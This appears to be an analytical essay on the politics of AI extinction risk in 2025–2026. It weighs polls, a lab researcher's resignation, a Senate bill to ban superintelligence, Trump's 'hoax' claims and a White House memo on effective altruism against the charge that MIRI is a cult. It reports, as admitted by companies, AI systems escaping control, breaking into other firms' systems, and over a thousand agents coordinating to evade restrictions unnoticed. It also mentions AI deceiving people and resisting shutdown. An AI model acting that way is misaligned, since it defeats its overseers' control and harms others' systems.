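| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 Sept. 2026 | US adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |

These figures can't show a trend, because none of the pollsters repeated a question about extinction after the book appeared. The two YouGov polls are the closest to a repeat. Anyone who worries about AI ending the human race should also worry about "a technology" doing it, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first, but it was slightly lower. Although people don't answer polls that logically, the two polls give no sign that the book or its reviews had moved the public much by March 2026.

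The September figures look far higher, though the wording explains some of that. A person can be "somewhat concerned" that AI could potentially threaten human survival and still think it unlikely. Where pollsters repeated a question, opinion was steadier. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Six months later, after the alarm over Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac found 53 percent. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63 percent in February, and an AP-NORC poll found 64 percent in October, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Much of the public's unease seems to have built up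 before September 2026, although the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives a different impression. A good deal of that unease concerned jobs and schools, which are not MIRI's subject.

Support for stopping depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing and carrying on for the sake of the benefits, and 48 percent chose to pause while 31 percent chose to carry on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. So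 depending on the question, between three in ten and two-thirds of Americans favor something like step 5.

Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. Of those who scored well, 79 percent called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those who scored badly. The quiz included questions about whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so anybody who had followed the warnings would have scored well, and the gap doesn't establish that knowledge leads to worry. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46 percent supported unrestricted development.

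Disbelief may be a smaller problem for MIRI than how little believing in the danger changes voters' priorities. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

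Shortly after its poll, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Bannon. The proposal was roughly the same as step 5, but the statement included no odds of doom or parables, so people could back a ban without vouching for Yudkowsky.

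### Lab staff speak out

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. When he resigned on 7 or 8 September 2026, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) writes that the alarm spread quickly, mainly because Coxon's colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that thinking about how to stop that had been "literally my day job."

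Other researchers whom Common Dreams quoted alongside them had different fears. Jonathan Richard Schwarz said he left DeepMind over the concentration of power in AI companies. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that AI could go badly in a number of ways and that humanity would be lucky to avoid them all. These people chose to speak, so they are not a representative sample of the field, and none of them expressed MIRI's near-certainty. But readers who had discounted the warning because it came from Yudkowsky's admirers could now hear it from people who train and study AI systems for a living.

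Within a week, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it.

Musk had meanwhile called the alarm over Coxon a "psy op," or psychological operation, that someone had prepared long in advance. He was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who noticed that "AI doomers" had amplified Coxon's posts within minutes. Thayer traced those accounts to two funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors had also invested in Anthropic. He also found it convenient that Coxon spoke up just after Sanders had announced a bill.

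The shared funding is worth knowing about, but the early amplification is much weaker evidence, because people who already feared extinction would have shared such a post within minutes whether or not anyone had planned it. Whatever his connections, Coxon was attacking the company that the donors had invested in.

### Sanders and the ban

Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that leading Democrats were still avoiding a position on Sanders's call for a pause in August 2026. Sanders had also been the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on new data centers, in late 2025. Most Democrats who were asked about the moratorium rejected it, but less than a year later candidates of both parties wanted state-level pauses.

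On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill close to the halt MIRI proposes. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, sets out its terms. Nobody could develop or deploy a superintelligence, and unlike MIRI's halt, this ban would be permanent. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had rules in place, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide. Offenders could face up to twenty years in prison.

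Sanders met Yudkowsky in 2026, but the announcement mentions neither MIRI nor the book. It cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that AIs had escaped their control and broken into other companies' systems. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quotes the companies' old promises to stop if their systems became unsafe.

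Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban and said he was siding with "doomers" who fear "a literal apocalypse." The 2025 reviews had used the same vocabulary. But Axios added in the same sentence that the industry's top leaders also contemplate such an outcome, which makes the fear harder to dismiss as eccentric.

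After Coxon resigned, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, argued that "even a 5% chance" of a released bioweapon, an AI-backed dictatorship or a rogue AI hacker was too great. None of his examples is extinction, and 5 percent is far below Yudkowsky's 99.5. Politicians seem to have been able to support a pause without accepting most of MIRI's case.

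### "Hoax"

On 14 September Trump wrote on Truth Social that fears of AI "destroying Humanity" were a hoax like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that Trump named Amodei, and that Vice President JD Vance and Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump. The same day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience over the speaker that the robots "will not be taking over." Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds that Trump spoke of a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

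Trump's accusation of a hoax differs from the cult charge. A person can hardly be guilty of both over the same belief, because a hoaxer knows the story is false and a cult member believes it too firmly. Trump was also accusing company leaders and Democrats, not MIRI. His statement about the robots contradicts steps 3 and 4, but he gave no reason for it.

He reasonably asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but it is at least as good a reason to believe them, because people seldom invent a danger if doing so would ruin their own companies. Skeptics whom Ough describes reply that costly rules would keep out new rivals.

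Politico's poll ran from the day before Trump's posts to the day after. Only 26 percent of respondents thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Sixty percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters, and the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain" of it.

A few days later the parties looked further apart. YouGov's poll of 18–21 September found that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. The gap on the Sanders bill had been 9 points (72 and 63 percent) in the poll published before Trump's posts. The two gaps aren't really comparable, because the first concerns how strongly people feel and the second concerns support for a policy, though Republicans may have begun to follow their president.

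### The memo about effective altruism

Officials also attacked EA by name that week. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

On 24 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that a memo was circulating in the White House. A political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it to paint EA as "a fringe, cultish collective." That phrase is the reporters', and the lines they quote from the memo do not include "cult." The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over living ones. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried,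 as well as Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whom it describes as having helped to build the EA network.

The parts of the memo that Curi and Caputo report don't mention MIRI. The man the memo singles out runs a company whose main work MIRI would like to make illegal. The memo could still hurt MIRI's reputation, because MIRI took millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and shares many supporters with EA, and few voters will distinguish the two. Someone who believed all of the memo's criticism would think less of certain people's priorities, but whether EA cares too much about shrimp has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

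Anthropic had been distancing itself from EA well before this. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said EA was not a theme there. Dario Amodei has also denied being a member. Time nonetheless found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Neither the memo nor the reviews of MIRI's book, which were about other people, can have caused these denials. Bankman-Fried's conviction is a more likely cause, since it damaged EA's reputation and his company FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic. The denials did not protect the Amodeis from the memo, which suggests that disowning a label does little for an organization once its opponents find the label useful.

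The officials' reported remarks do not refer to any review or profile of MIRI, so they do not show that the theme came from the press. If anything, people in the technology industry called the movement a cult before journalists did. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was talking about a "doomer cult" in the summer of 2025, before the reviews appeared, and the investor Marc Andreessen had used the word "cult" two years before that. By 2026 Sacks preferred "Doomer Industrial Complex," which is about money and influence. Trump has used the word "hoax" about his opponents for years. Ian Duncan's essay on the rationalists' social scene came out the same month as the memo, but the memo's themes of shrimp, abortion and foreigners do not resemble it.

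### MIRI looks for other messengers

MIRI described its strategy in a December 2025 fundraising appeal, its first in six years, which had a target of $6 million. It said that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had reached millions of viewers and that several members of Congress had told its staff the book affected their thinking. It also acknowledged that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

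MIRI had noticed that people were more receptive to warnings about superintelligence when they heard them through channels they already trusted. For 2026 it therefore planned to produce less new material and help others warn their own audiences. It also wanted more spokespeople, and someone to measure which arguments worked. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers already did most of the talking to officials. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher spoke to scientific advisers of the UN Secretary-General.

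MIRI did not say it was seeking allies because of the cult label, and any campaign with a communications staff of about seven would want them. Still, the plan suits an organization with that problem, because people who hear the argument from a pastor or union official they know are less likely to associate it with a cult or the golden top hat. The message stayed as stark as before, with the same title and the same prediction that everyone will die.

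Some people close to the cause doubted that MIRI could manage the change. In the discussion of the appeal, one critic complained that Yudkowsky and his colleagues tend to answer criticism with anger, which is a worse handicap in a lobbying group than in a research institute. A MIRI employee replied patiently and at length. Another reader, implicitly criticizing MIRI's senior people, praised the employee for communicating at least as well as they had in recent years.

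### Harm, no effect or free publicity

More people took the danger of superintelligence seriously at the end of 2026 than when the book appeared, at least in Congress and in public statements from AI labs. The cult framing may still have done harm. Support could have risen because AI advanced and lab staff spoke out, and it might have risen further if nobody had called MIRI a cult.

| If the framing was | It predicts | What happened |
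|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Belief stalls after the reviews, mostly among people who have heard of MIRI. Politicians adopt the policy but avoid its authors | YouGov's figures barely moved by March 2026, but no poll asked about MIRI. Sanders met Yudkowsky, then cited the companies |
| Harmless | Belief follows incidents and warnings from the laboratories. The reviews leave no trace | The political surge came in September 2026, after both |
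| Good publicity | Hostile coverage sells books and brings in people who would not have heard the case | The book became a best-seller, but it also had an advertising campaign and famous endorsers |

The second row fits best, though national polls are poor at detecting the first. Suppose that one adult in ten has seen MIRI described as a cult, and that the description lowers the share of those people who fear extinction by ten percentage points. That large effect on them would lower the national figure by only one point (0.1 × 10), which is less than the 2.2-point margin of error on a poll of 2,000 people. By the same arithmetic, a label that most of the public has never encountered cannot have held back public opinion very far.

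The proportion of people who have encountered the cult portrayal is surely much higher among politicians, journalists and AI researchers than among the general public, so any harm is more likely to be there. Sanders's choice of evidence is consistent with wanting the policy without being associated with its other supporters. It is also consistent with good judgment, because a company's admission that it lost control of its own product is stronger evidence than a prediction in a book.

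Coxon's resignation is the closest thing to a test of whether MIRI's reputation hurt its case. He reached much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky and Soares, without their reputation, and dozens of legislators responded within days. The book had far less effect on Congress. But Coxon was also an insider who gave up his job, and he spoke two months after a thousand AI agents had escaped, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to reputation. Critics also took only days to call his warning a psychological operation, which suggests that without the word "cult" they would probably have found something else to use against MIRI.

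Publicity could also make MIRI better known while hurting its cause. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), published eight months before the book, also blamed the warnings for inspiring the AI companies. Landau-Taylor had raised this worry with MIRI's then head in 2013 and reports being told that it might well turn out that way. Landau-Taylor predicted that the warnings would inspire governments too, and that they would advance AI for military purposes rather than stop it. By September 2026 this had partly come true, as the Trump administration was racing China for the most powerful AI it could get and called the danger a hoax.
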